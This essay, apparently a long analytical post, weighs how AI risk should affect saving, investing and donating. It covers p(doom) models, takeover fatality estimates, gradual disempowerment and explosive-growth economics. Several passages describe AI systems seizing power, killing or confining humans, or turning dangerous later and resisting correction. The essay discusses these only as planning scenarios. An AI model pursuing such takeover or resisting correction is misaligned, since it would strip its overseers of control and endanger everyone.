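An AI takeover might not kill everyone. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if AIs that badly defy their developers' intentions seized effectively all power, there would be about a 25% chance of human extinction, and on average about half the people now living would die. He argues that even a slight concern for people might be enough for the AIs to spare humanity, because doing so would probably delay their industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they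 could eventually reach.

A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thinks the chance that an AI takeover kills billions is closer to 50% than 99%. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects either fairly few deaths or extinction. He argues that people would fight back, so AIs are unlikely to kill them merely as a by-product of building factories.

If the saver's 20% were the chance of a takeover, Greenblatt's figures would imply a 5% chance of human extinction and a 10% chance that she would survive the takeover. But even if she survived, her savings might be useless. Greenblatt mentions that an AI might boil the oceans while keeping people in a shelter, where she couldn't sell her shares or return to her land.

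*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of AI takeover. In one, the AI captures all physical capital and sets people's incomes as it likes, possibly at zero. Even a generous AI would have no particular reason to give savers more than spendthrifts, so this outcome counts as doom for a person's savings.

In the other, the AI respects human property, and two economies grow side by side. The human share of the total shrinks towards nothing, but that doesn't make humans poorer. Suppose human-owned capital grows by 2% a year, while AI-owned capital starts at a tenth of that size and grows by 30%. In twenty years the human share falls from 91% to 7%, yet humans own about 50% more than they did at the start. Her shares could keep paying dividends throughout. Growiec and colleagues warn that the two economies may come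 into conflict over energy, land and minerals, and the AI may then stop respecting property.

### Losing control while the markets stay open

Humans could also lose control without any seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes companies and governments handing more and more work and decisions to AI because those that refuse fall behind. In the milder version, people keep considerable wealth but have less and less say in what the economy produces. The world survives in that version, and a saver may need dividends to replace her wages.

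In the harsher version, people struggle to afford basic needs even though the economy looks rich. AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and suppliers stop making things that only humans want. Entertainment might be nearly free while food and housing become very expensive.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which AI takes people's jobs and leaves them unable to afford what they need to survive. Someone with savings would reach that point later than someone without. Suppose she has $200,000 in savings that only keep up with inflation, and needs $20,000 a year for necessities. If the price of necessities also rises with inflation, the money lasts ten years. If it rises 10% a year faster than inflation, the money lasts a little over seven. If she instead owns assets that rise as fast as the price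 of necessities, it lasts ten years again. So what she owns matters in this scenario until suppliers stop selling necessities to people at any price.

### A small group in charge

Power could also pass to a few people. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar describes how organisations with better AI could use it to gain still more control. Within each organisation, AI workers loyal to a few people at the top could replace human employees. Those people might then decide who gets the benefits of AI.

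They might leave the stock market alone, in which case savings could matter a lot. They might give everyone the same allowance, which would make savings less important, or confiscate everything and reward their friends. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI which replaces human labour will entrench existing power and weaken society's incentive to care about people. But the essay's "capital" includes factories and data centres as well as money. A person with an index fund owns a small share of these facilities but doesn't control them, so she depends on the people in charge to respect her claim.

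In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) discuss a similar worry about universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone. Democracy and the welfare state may have flourished partly because workers were useful and could strike. If their labour becomes comparatively worthless, the payments could stop, and people with little saved might be unable to support themselves.

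Trammell and Ho suggest that this may be too fatalistic, because rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose labour the market doesn't value much. Wealthy taxpayers also pay for the courts that stop them from cheating one another. A similar arrangement could protect small shareholders. The saver can't count on that, but she may have a good chance of keeping her savings.

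### When the banks fail

A cyberattack on payment systems, an engineered pandemic or a war could make her account useless while leaving most people alive. In the first days, banknotes would help if cards stopped working. After that, food, clean water and medicine would matter more. If the disruption lasted months, she would want tools, land she could farm, and neighbours who knew how to farm.

The collapse is the one outcome in the table where physical goods clearly beat financial wealth. It still counts as a surviving world, even if her account never reopens, because $1,000 worth of food would leave her in a very different position from a $1,000 bank balance. The collapse therefore affects her choice between them.

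The loss of financial wealth may also be only temporary. A bank that can't pay its depositors this month may be able to next year, and shares in a company whose factories survive may recover. Someone who had spent all her savings on tinned food would have no savings left to rebuild with.

### A boom before the end

The case for spending early assumed that saving always leaves her with less to enjoy before doom, but saving could leave her with more if her investments soar first.

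In the same ending of *AI 2027*, the economy booms before the AI kills humanity in mid-2030. Growth is enormous in 2028, and by late 2029 the Dow Jones index of American shares has passed one million, most diseases have cures, and people who no longer work collect a luxurious basic income.

The formal model in *The Economics of p(doom)* also allows for a delay. An AI might value only part of what people need, for example, and keep supplying the rest until it invents a way to separate the two. Or an AI that starts out with good goals might turn dangerous later and resist correction. In the model, the chance of doom is

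p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

where p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ that it then takes over, p₃ that its goals are wrong from the start, and p₄ that it can't be corrected if its goals are right at first. Suppose these are 80%, 50%, 30% and 30%. The total is about 20%, the saver's own figure, and 8 points of it come from AI that goes wrong only later. That leaves time for a boom.

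Suppose shares rise tenfold between 2028 and 2030, and the world ends on the last day of 2032. At the start of 2027, the saver can either spend $6,000 that year or invest it and have $60,000 at the end of 2030. Her other spending in 2027 is $54,000. Her utility is logarithmic, and the table ignores tax.

| What she does with the $6,000 | Her other yearly spending in 2031 and 2032 | Utility gained before the end |
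|---|---|---|
| Spends it in 2027 | Any amount | 0.11 |
| Invests it, then spends $30,000 a year in 2031 and 2032 | $54,000 | 0.88 |
| The same | $20,000, after losing her job to AI | 1.83 |
| The same | $540,000, because her income rose tenfold too | 0.11 |
| Invests it, then spends $1,200 a year to make it last fifty years | $54,000 | 0.04 |

If her income stays the same, investing gives her eight times as much as spending the money immediately, in a world that ends less than six years later. If her income rises as fast as her shares, the two options are about equal.

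The last row is a serious problem for this strategy, because she won't know that the world ends in 2032. In *AI 2027*, most people take each quiet week of the boom as further evidence that the AI is safe. If she comes to share that confidence, she will plan to spread her gains over a long life and will have spent hardly any of them when the world ends. She does best if she takes some of the money out while she still feels unsure.

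It also matters when she can get at her savings. If the world ends in 2032, she can still benefit from money she is able to spend in 2031, but not from money she has decided to leave untouched until 2045. The usual 10% penalty for emptying an American retirement account early would be small compared with a tenfold gain.

A boom is also dangerous for anyone who bets on doom by short selling AI companies. Rising share prices could make them lose everything by 2030, even if they are right that doom is coming.

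### Calling too much of the future doom

A frightened saver can also make the opposite mistake of treating every alarming future as doom. *Citrini's Scenario Is a Great but Deeply Flawed Thought* discusses a scenario in which real wage growth collapses while output booms. A household that got into trouble in that scenario would be very glad of its savings.

This mistake can change how much she should save. Suppose her 20% is made up of a 10% chance of doom and a 10% chance of a bleak world that she survives. In the bleak world, she has an even chance of keeping her savings; otherwise they are worth nothing. If she keeps them, she lives on $20,000 a year, including what she draws from them. As before, the danger date is ten years away and savings only keep up with inflation.

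When she counted the whole 20% as doom, her best yearly contribution was $0 with γ = 1 and $900 with γ = 2. Now it is about $3,100 with γ = 1 and about $9,000 with γ = 2, which is 50% more than the $6,000 she would save if she saw no danger. An extra dollar is worth much more to her at $20,000 a year than at $54,000, and with γ = 2 this outweighs both the risk of doom and the risk of losing her savings.

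The result depends heavily on the chance that she keeps her savings. If that chance were one in ten instead of one in two, she should contribute about $3,000 with γ = 2 and nothing with γ = 1. Still, before she cuts her contributions because of a 20% p(doom), she should ask how much of that 20% comes from outcomes in which money would be useless.

### Are these outcomes too varied to plan for?

Someone could accept all of this and still not plan for these outcomes, because they call for conflicting preparations. Shares are useful if AI slowly takes over the economy while markets stay open, but not if the stock exchange closes for good. Farmland is useful in a collapse, but a new government might confiscate it. If Levin is right that a takeover would kill either few people or everyone, some of the outcomes in between are unlikely. Someone who prepares for one particular outcome will probably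 face a different one.

That is a good argument against elaborate preparations, but some simple ones help in several outcomes, so she doesn't need to know which is coming. Savings that she can withdraw within days would help if she lost her job, if necessities became expensive, if a boom gave her a few good years, or if a new regime took over but respected property. They would also help if life went on as usual and her boiler broke down. Money locked away until retirement is less useful in most of these cases, so fear of them is a reason to keep part of her savings within reach.

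Accounts are least useful when the banks fail, and basic supplies cover the first few weeks of a failure. Some food, water, essential medicine and banknotes might cost her $500, and she can eat the food later if nothing happens. A bunker or a remote farm costs far more and is hard to sell quickly. Unless she thinks a long collapse is much more likely than the other outcomes, that money would be more useful to her in an account she can draw on.

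## When money can change the odds

In every example so far, the chance of doom has stayed the same whether the saver spent her money, invested it or bought tinned food. This premise about the odds fails if she gives money to people trying to prevent a catastrophe, such as researchers working on how to control advanced AI.

Suppose she has W dollars put away for after the danger date and gives x of them to this work. The chance of doom is now p(x), which falls as x rises. Write D for her utility if doom comes, and S for her utility if the world survives, which depends on the W − x dollars she has left. Then

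EU(x) = p(x)·D + (1 − p(x))·S(W − x)

Another dollar lowers the chance of doom by −p′(x), where p′ is the slope of p, and this is worth S − D to her for each unit of probability. The dollar also costs her its marginal utility, S′, but only if the world survives. She should give it if

−p′(x)·(S − D) > (1 − p(x))·S′(W − x)

Dividing both sides by S′ puts this in money:

−p′(x)·L > 1 − p(x)

where L = (S − D)/S′ is what it is worth to her, in dollars, to survive. Doom no longer drops out, because a worse doom makes L larger and strengthens the case for giving. A higher chance of doom also makes giving cheaper, because she is less likely to be around to miss the money.

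In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) derives a similar condition for a whole society. He assumes people would otherwise spend the money immediately, so they lose a full dollar of enjoyment instead of 1 − p dollars.

### A million dollars and one life

American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide which safety measures are worth paying for. At that rate, a person would give up $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. The effect of money on the risk of doom is much harder to estimate. Suppose, optimistically, that $1 billion of well-chosen work lowers that risk by 0.01 percentage points.

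Suppose a saver gives away all of her $1 million, and this lowers the chance of doom by one in ten million. If she values her own life at $10 million, that reduction is worth $1 to her, but she gives up $1 million that she had an 80% chance of being able to use. For the gift to leave her better off, it would have to cut the chance of doom by about 8 percentage points, or she would have to value her life at $8 trillion.

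The answer changes if she cares about other people. There are about 8 billion of them, so reducing the risk by one in ten million saves 800 lives on average. Even if she values a stranger's life at only $1,000, a ten-thousandth of her own, saving that many is enough to justify the gift.

Money reduces the risk much less in Jones's model. In his main example, at most half of the risk can be removed, and spending a full year of American GDP, about $29 trillion, would remove a quarter of the total risk. The table shows what the first $1 million would achieve under each assumption.

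| Assumption | Fall in the chance of doom | Worth to her alone | Average lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion buys 0.01 points | 1 in 10 million | $1 | 800 |
| Jones's formula, 20% risk | 1 in 420 million | 2 cents | 19 |
| Jones's formula, 1% risk | 1 in 8 billion | a tenth of a cent | 1 |

A selfish saver can ignore the effect in every row, but an altruist has to compare it with other ways to help strangers. Some global health charities can save a life for a few thousand dollars. That is more than the $1,250 per life in the first row but far less than the roughly $52,000 in the second.

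These figures count only people alive today. *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism*, an essay on longtermist charity, also counts everyone who might ever live. Its widest estimate equates cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points with saving 5 × 10⁵¹ lives. Someone who accepts that number will put reducing the risk ahead of almost any other use of money, so her choice depends mostly on her view of future people and very little on her finances.

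A large foundation has no old age to save for, but it has a problem that the saver doesn't. It spends enough to use up the best opportunities. Suppose a foundation with $10 billion starts at the optimistic rate, and each further billion achieves 20% less than the one before. The first billion saves a life for every $1,250 and the seventh for every $4,800. If a health charity can save lives for $5,000 each, the foundation should spend $7 billion on reducing the risk and give the other $3 billion to the charity. (This ignores the fact that doom would also cut short the lives the charity saves.)

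### Why selfish people might vote for a tax

In Jones's main example, a society of entirely selfish people facing a 1% risk of extinction should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which cuts the risk to 0.67%. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, he finds that the best share averages 8.1% of GDP, though it is zero in a third of them because the risk is too small or too hard to reduce. Growiec and Prettner calculate that even if the probability of doom is as low as LeCun estimates, a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to eliminate the risk.

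The selfish society gives a lot because everyone in Jones's model pays together, while the selfish saver, acting alone, gives nothing. In his main example, when every American spends a first dollar, each gets about $3 worth of extra safety. An American who spends a dollar alone gets about a 340-millionth of that. A selfish saver who believes Jones's figures should vote for a tax to fund safety work but donate nothing herself.

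The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a lecture, describes human survival as a global public good. A country that pays to reduce the risk of extinction also protects every other country, so governments too have a reason to wait for others to pay.

If the danger from AI never passes, surviving the first ten years is worth less to the 35-year-old, so L is lower. Suppose she reaches 45 and would otherwise live to 90. With no further danger from AI, she has 45 years ahead of her. If a hazard of 2.2% a year continues, she can expect about 28, and at 6.9% a year only 14. Growiec and Prettner see a paradox here, because people who recognise a greater risk of extinction become more impatient and so have less reason to invest in preventing it. The effect is weaker for a danger that people can get past for good.

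### What Alice could do with a million dollars

In the Alice and Bob story, Bob offers Alice $1 million for her $1.5 million house. One reader thought the story left out that Alice would really use the money to try to stop the Earth from exploding. If $1 million could reduce the danger somewhat, the trade might easily be a good one.

Another reader doubted that it could, because people almost never have a noticeable effect on a global problem with only a million dollars, and Alice wouldn't even have time to put together a team of researchers. The reader also thought projects on AI risk weren't short of money at the time.

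The first reader replied that Alice must have some reason for her 50% estimate. If she is that sure the Earth will explode tomorrow, she probably knows something about how it would happen, and a million dollars usually achieves little because the person spending it lacks that kind of knowledge. But the reader accepted that the original calculation stands if nothing Alice does can change the odds.

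If Alice is selfish and values her life at $10 million, her spending has to reduce the danger by about 9 percentage points. She might manage that if she knows where the bomb is. The 35-year-old, by contrast, got her 20% estimate from surveys, arguments and the opinions of people who disagree with one another, and she can't work out from these whom to pay to reduce the risk.

### Giving now or later

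An altruist who has decided to give still has to choose when. A donor who waits does better if

R·q·e > 1

where R is how many times her money multiplies in the meantime, q is the chance that it can still affect the outcome when she spends it, and e is how much a dollar achieves then compared with now.

In the podcast conversation *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, the philosopher Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson, both of the research organisation Forethought, make the case for waiting. An intelligence explosion is a period when AI does the work of improving AI, so progress becomes very fast. They think a donor who expects transformative AI could plausibly multiply her money 10 to 100 times, because markets haven't priced in its arrival. They also argue that she shouldn't treat AGI as a deadline for giving. They think donors should give most charitable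 money during the explosion, when it could pay for huge amounts of AI labour, which would make e larger.

*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a reply from the charitable funding platform Manifund, argues that large donors should give 30% to 50% of their current budget before the end of 2029. It reports that a draft by MacAskill suggested perhaps 5%. Many other future donors also hold their wealth in AI companies. A donor with $1 billion might provide half of this year's funding. If she waits until it is worth $10 billion, others whose stock rose just as much may be giving $1 trillion a year, and she would provide 1% of the total.

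This assumes that a dollar's value falls in proportion to total funding. If it falls only with the square root of total funding, then e is about 1/22 when funding goes from $2 billion to $1 trillion, and even a tenfold return leaves her worse off for waiting. But if the new donations never come and total funding only rises tenfold with the market, e is about 0.32, and waiting is better as long as q is above 32%. So the choice depends heavily on whether other donors give. *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future* (nescio13, 2026) quotes MacAskill describing the money released by Anthropic's stock market listing as "a huge unlock" that will arrive over the next year. That supports Manifund's forecast and suggests that donors who want to give before that money arrives have little time.

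Manifund's other reasons concern q and the difficulty of spending well. If AI can do everything, including run a foundation, people may already have lost the power to steer AI. New organisations take years to find good staff and earn trust, however much money they have, and donors need practice at giving. MacAskill partly agrees. He thinks there are good opportunities now worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and that gifts which make later giving more effective may be the best. Manifund hands out grants, so it would benefit if donors took its advice.

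The expected return is also in dispute. A commenter on *Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines* suggested that specialised AI funds might return 50% to 100% a year, as some recently had. Three years of that would multiply the money by 3.4 to 8. The original poster, who usually assumes 5% a year after inflation, replied that a few spectacular years are no reason to expect more, because other investors have seen them too. At 5%, R is only 1.16 after three years, so there is little to gain by waiting.

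The post gives a schedule for someone who thinks donations will stop mattering after the singularity, the point at which AI transforms everything. If she knew it was five years away, she would give 20% of her money each year, and if it was ten years away, 10%. If she thinks the two equally likely, she gives 15% a year for five years and then 5% a year for another five. With a spread of dates centred on seven years away, she gives about 20% in the first year and less each year after, recalculating before each donation.

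Other donors want to have money left to spend after AGI. In the model from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, if these donors fund too little safety research beforehand, everyone dies and the money they kept is useless.

There may be nobody left to help if AI goes badly, but some people and animals could still need help if it goes well. AI could take so many jobs that billions of people have no wages, even in a rich world, and what is good for humans may not be good for animals. Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026) discusses how donors might spend money after superintelligence arrives. Money set aside for this doesn't change the odds of doom, so a donor can ignore doom when choosing how to invest it, just as the saver can with her pension.

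Zvi Mowshowitz writes that money loses impact over time for anyone who can use it to improve the outcome, but he also wants people to stay financially healthy in case someone later offers them a chance to make a real difference. Jeff Kaufman still saves for an ordinary retirement, but he is giving away a larger share of his income than he used to. In a post read out on the EA Forum Podcast (2026), he says he gives more because transformative AI is coming very quickly and this is a key time to push for a good result.

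### Shares in the companies that build AI

Money can also raise the odds of doom. If a saver's investment helps an AI developer grow faster, and faster growth is dangerous, the same condition applies to that investment with the sign reversed.

Mowshowitz advises worried people not to invest in any AI company that could run short of funds. He makes an exception for Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, which have so much cash that their share price hardly affects what they can spend. Someone who buys a listed company's shares normally buys them from another investor, so the company gets none of the money. It benefits only indirectly, because a higher share price lets it raise funds or pay its staff more cheaply.

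The exception is now narrower. Anthropic wasn't on the stock market when he wrote, and now that it is, a listing is no longer strong evidence that a developer has all the money it needs. A company can also raise money by selling new shares when it lists, and people who buy those shares fund it directly. Even the largest companies are now borrowing heavily for data centres.

The sums are still tiny for one person. Suppose an extra $1 trillion for AI developers would raise the chance of doom by one percentage point. If the 35-year-old puts her $50,000 into their shares, and as much as 1% of it reaches the companies, the added risk to her own life is worth less than a hundredth of a cent. The added risk to everyone amounts to 0.04 deaths on average. At the optimistic rate of $1,250 per life saved, a $50 donation would offset that harm. Both rates are guesses, and she may object to owning the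 shares regardless. If she buys newly issued shares in a developer that is short of cash, nearly all her money reaches the company, and the average rises to about four deaths.

### Comfortable improbabilities

Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" essay, which Ladish was answering, warns people who plan only for survival. He imagines someone with a clever scheme for saving the world. Despite strong arguments that it won't work, the person proposes to act as if it will, because otherwise everyone is dead anyway.

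Yudkowsky answers that the worlds that survive are more likely to be ones where people faced how bad things were, kept improving their chances, and were ready when something unexpectedly went right. People who assume away one unpleasant fact also tend to assume away the next. He writes that even if an expected-utility argument could justify betting everything on one unlikely assumption, "you'd get to make exactly one of them, ever". The scheme also takes effort away from work that might have helped. Ladish accepts that "playing to your outs" can encourage this mistake, though he tells people not to make it.

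The warning doesn't apply to a saver who ignores doom when she picks a fund, because she still believes doom has a 20% chance and weighs each surviving world by its probability. It would apply if she also assumed that AI will respect her property, that growth will be explosive, and that the one company she has chosen will win. If survival has an 80% chance and these three assumptions have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, each given the ones before, her plan would depend on four things that have only a 2.4% chance of all happening.

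At each step she can ask whether her money would be useless if the assumption were false. Her money would be useless if the world didn't survive. But she will still have rent to pay if growth is ordinary or another company wins, so she has to plan for those cases too.

A donor can't assume that the world will survive whatever she does. If she did, she would see no benefit in reducing the risk and would keep her money. If she assumed instead that her favourite project would succeed, she would give it too much. She has to use her actual estimates of the danger and of how much each project would reduce it.

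## What a saved dollar is worth under explosive growth

A saver can't assume that growth will be explosive, but she can work out what her savings would do for her if it were. Let R be the number of dollars, after inflation, that a dollar saved today turns into. Let c be her household's own spending in that world, divided by its spending today. The value of a saved dollar is then

V = R × c^(−γ)

On this scale, a dollar spent today is worth 1. If V is 10, a saved dollar will add ten times as much to her wellbeing in that world as it would if she spent it today.

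An economy growing at 30% a year reaches ten times its present size in a little under nine years. Suppose her shares grow tenfold with it.

| Her own spending | Value of a saved dollar, γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises tenfold | 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Doubles | 5 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Stays the same | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Falls by a quarter | 13 | 18 | 32 |
| Halves | 20 | 40 | 160 |

The boom and the shares are the same in every row, yet the value ranges from almost nothing to 160. It depends on how much of the growth reaches her own household, and the size of the economy doesn't appear in the formula.

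If someone lives entirely off shares, their wealth grows as fast as the shares do, so c equals R and the value is R^(1−γ). With γ = 1 the value is always 1, however big the boom, and with a higher γ it is less than 1. But most of the 35-year-old's wealth is her future salary. If AI replaces her labour, her spending could fall while her shares soar. This displacement is the main reason a boom might make savings more valuable to her.

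### Musk's advice

In January 2026 Musk told listeners to the podcast *Moonshots* not to worry about "squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years". According to Gizmodo's *World’s Richest Man Says Don’t Bother Saving for Retirement*, he expects AI to make things so cheap that money hardly matters and everyone has a "universal high income".

In the formula, Musk's prediction means a very large c for everyone. If the saver's spending rises a hundredfold and her shares only tenfold, he is right about saving, because a saved dollar is worth 0.1 with γ = 1 and 0.001 with γ = 2.

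If prices fall by 90%, a $100 note left in a drawer buys ten times as much, so its R is 10. Falling prices make savings less useful only for people who already have plenty to spend, and someone with no wages or savings can't buy even cheap things. Musk's advice therefore depends on the high income arriving, not just on goods becoming cheap. The podcast's host, Peter Diamandis, asked him whether governments would tax corporate profits to pay for that income. According to Gizmodo, Musk hesitated and then turned to his advice about retirement.

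Gizmodo argues that saving does no real harm, because the saver will have everything she needs if Musk is right and will be glad of the money if he is wrong. Like the argument for ignoring doom, this leaves out what she could have enjoyed by spending the money sooner. Under the earlier assumptions, with γ = 1, a 12% chance that another dollar will be worth almost nothing to her within ten years is enough for her to stop contributing.

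For someone with no other pension, though, wrongly believing Musk could mean decades of poverty, so Gizmodo's warning makes more sense for that person.

The Bloomberg columnist Allison Schrager answered Musk later that month in *Musk is wrong about AI and retirement*, which describes two good futures. In one, AI resembles railways or electricity, which transformed life while American growth averaged just under 2% a year between 1850 and 1929. Share prices would rise, but not by enough to make up for how little Americans save. In the other, AI speeds up innovation. Even then, Schrager argues, a cure for cancer would give people more years of retirement to pay for. She also expects them to want human carers, whose wages would probably rise.

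Her faster future is much less extreme than Musk's. She mostly disputes his forecast, and says less about what a saved dollar would be worth if everyone did receive a huge income. She grants that nobody would need retirement savings if AI killed everyone, but she thinks that future is far less likely and says it shouldn't dictate anyone's strategy.

### When owning replaces working

Rudolf L, who writes the blog No Set Gauge, thinks money will matter more after AGI, contrary to those who say it won't matter. At present, talent is hard to buy because brilliant people are rare, hard to recognise and often unwilling to work for whoever pays most. Anyone with enough computing power can copy an AI that does brilliant work. Money would then buy results more easily than ever, while people without it would have no labour worth selling. Those who own capital when this happens would keep their lead,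 because nobody could work their way up.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, explain why this would break with the past. They point out that a workshop with more hammers than workers gains little from another hammer. Accumulating capital has therefore tended to lower its return and raise wages, and in rich countries capital has earned only 20% to 40% of national income. Robots that can do any job would remain useful however many there were, so the share of income going to their owners would approach 100%.

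Trammell and Patel expect shares to do well, but they think an ordinary house is less suited than almost any other kind of capital to benefit from automation, because it plays no part in making computers, robots or energy. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, and 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022.

Suppose the saver loses her job for good in a boom that multiplies her shares by ten. Each year she draws 4% of their value and receives a $15,000 state benefit. Before the boom she spent $54,000 a year.

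| Shares she owned before the boom | Yearly spending afterwards | Value of one more saved dollar, γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $15,000 | 36 | 130 |
| $50,000 | $35,000 | 15 | 24 |
| $150,000 | $75,000 | 7 | 5 |
| $500,000 | $215,000 | 2.5 | 0.6 |

The first dollars saved are worth far more than later ones. With γ = 2, someone who already has $500,000 in shares would do better to spend the next dollar today than save it, even though she is certain to lose her job. So Rudolf L can be right that capital will matter more than ever, even if an extra dollar of it is worth little to people who already own a lot.

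She might also find other work. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* points out that some goods are "human-intrinsic." Part of the appeal of a concert, for example, is that people are performing it, even if robots could play just as well. If she earned $20,000 a year from work like that, the value in the $50,000 row would fall to about 10 at either level of risk aversion.

### Taxes, seizure and an end to money

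In the Astral Codex Ten post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply to Rudolf L, Scott Alexander calls it "pretty likely" that governments will tax large fortunes away. He argues that voters tolerate great wealth partly because capitalism produces growth, and that they might feel less generous towards immortal plutocrats who no longer do anything.

Redistribution lowers the value of a saved dollar because taxes reduce R and payments raise c. Suppose a tax takes half of her investment gains, so her $50,000 grows to $275,000 instead of $500,000, and the government replaces her $15,000 benefit with $60,000 a year. She now spends $71,000 a year, and one more saved dollar is worth about 4 with γ = 1 and 3 with γ = 2, down from 15 and 24. It is still worth more than a dollar spent today, but a larger payment could change that.

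Trammell and Patel think such a tax would be easier to introduce than today's taxes in some ways and harder in others. Governments would no longer need to leave people a large reward for hard work, but owners can move capital abroad, and fast growth makes this easier. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and sends all new investment to the one with lower taxes. If capital earns 5% a year, she will have twice as much there as in the other country after about a decade. If it earns 100%, this takes a year.

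The form of the help matters too. Trammell and Ho compare cash payments with free services, state investment funds and schemes that give citizens their own shares. A cash payment lasts only as long as the state keeps making it, whereas shareholders still receive dividends if a company moves to another country. The 35-year-old can get some of that security by buying an index fund, without waiting for a government scheme.

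A government or a company might also take the shares. If she has only a 50% chance of keeping them, a saved dollar is worth half as much, as long as her other income is the same either way. A dollar whose value starts at 24 is still worth having in that world with only a small chance of keeping it, but one that starts at 0.1 isn't, even if her property rights are secure.

Her shares could also fall behind the economy even if nobody interfered with them. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren (2024) notes that the industrial revolution created new kinds of capital, such as factories, that earned far more than land. Industrialists who had started with much less soon overtook the landowners. If AI does something similar, the economy might grow tenfold while the companies in her fund only double in value, making R equal to 2.

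An index fund would buy the new companies only after they went public. Trammell and Patel report that the share of American corporate capital held by private firms rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. They expect the trend to continue because outsiders find it hard to value a company whose main asset is secret technology. Anthropic has since gone public, so ordinary savers can now invest in one such company.

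The most radical objection is that the economy might stop using money. Rudolf L doubts this, because resources would still be finite even amid great abundance, and people and AIs could use prices to see what is scarce. He expects prices to survive unless a single AI plans everything. Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, imagines superintelligences that rule like benevolent gods and level out differences in wealth. He isn't optimistic, because the companies and governments in charge of AI would rather have it obey them than follow its own moral judgement. If it did happen, savings would be as useless as they would be under doom, though the world might be a wonderful place to live.

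### What a rich household could still want

So far, a household that grows rich has simply had more of the same things, but the value of a fortune depends on what is for sale. In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) suggest that another dollar of spending may already be worth almost nothing to Bill Gates or Jeff Bezos. They also give the example of Nathan Rothschild, an enormously wealthy banker who died of an infection in 1836, when no amount of money could buy an antibiotic.

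Trammell develops the idea in a talk, *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, using the example of a society whose only consumer good is horses. More horses make its members better off, but only up to a limit, and he thinks a middle-class person today is better off than that.

In his model, people spread their spending evenly over all the products available, and marginal utility depends on how much they spend on each one. If the number of products grows n times, the value of a saved dollar becomes

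V = R × (c/n)^(−γ)

If a household's shares and spending both rise tenfold and γ = 2, a saved dollar is worth 0.1 when there are no new products. It is worth 0.4 if the range of products doubles, and about 1 if the range roughly triples. If the range grows tenfold, the saved dollar is worth 10, because spending per product hasn't changed.

New products make saving more worthwhile only if they are different enough from existing ones. A double-sized loaf of bread adds nothing, because people could already buy two loaves, but a smartphone offers something that no number of horses can. Trammell concludes that people should save much more than standard models suggest, because the future will offer better things to spend money on. Scanlon (2019), in *New goods and asset prices*, also finds that growth in the number of product groups strengthens the incentive to save.

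People accept much lower returns in exchange for safety, as though their γ were high. Yet they also save for a future in which they expect to be richer, which makes more sense if their γ is low. New products could explain both, because they keep the next dollar useful as people get richer. Trammell notes that getting used to an expensive life could have a similar effect, as could wanting to keep up with neighbours who are also getting richer. A saver who estimates her γ from how cautiously she invests may therefore underestimate what money would be worth to her in a rich future.

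How fast useful new products would appear is uncertain. A commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* thinks new products have historically "significantly mitigated but not overturned" the fall in marginal utility as people get richer, and expects marginal utility to fall in an AI boom too. On this view, n in the formula would grow, but more slowly than c.

Some things can't become more plentiful. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, lists natural beaches, historical artefacts and human contact among the goods that could permanently hold back measured growth, and puts the chance of such a bottleneck at around one in three. If everyone has ten times as much to spend, the best beach house will probably cost at least ten times as much.

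Suppose the saver cares only about how her spending compares with everyone else's. If her shares, her spending and everyone else's spending all rise tenfold, a saved dollar is worth 1, whatever her γ. If her shares and everyone else's spending rise tenfold but her own spending stays the same, a saved dollar is worth 100 with γ = 2, compared with 10 if she cares only about what she can buy. So someone who minds falling behind has a much stronger reason to save against displacement.

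This doesn't mean she should buy land, because the land most likely to become a status symbol is already expensive. Trammell and Patel calculate that the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, and they don't expect the very rich to want ordinary houses around Kansas City.

Savings might also pay for a much longer life, as Schrager suggests. A retiree with $500,000 and no real return can spend $20,000 a year for 25 years, but only about $6,700 a year for 75. At a real return of 10%, she can spend about $55,000 a year for 25 years or $50,000 a year for 75. Living longer is therefore expensive mainly when returns are low. If explosive growth brings high returns, a retiree who starts with some savings could live off the returns almost indefinitely.

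### A race to own AI labour

In Maresca's 2025 model, AI replaces all human labour on the day transformative AI arrives, and households receive shares of the AI labour based on their wealth that day. In the main version, a household that is 10% richer than the others receives 10% more AI labour. In the most competitive version, it receives about 46% more. Saving therefore earns both the ordinary return and a claim on what used to be wages.

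The second reward, a larger share of AI labour for wealthier households, makes people save much more. Households in the model have logarithmic utility and expect productivity to grow by 30% a year after the transition. In the main version, they start by saving around 80% of everything the economy produces, which Maresca admits is extreme, and one-year interest rates reach 10% to 16%. When wealth has no effect on who gets the AI labour, households expecting the same boom save less than usual, and even draw down their wealth for the first 5 to 12 years.

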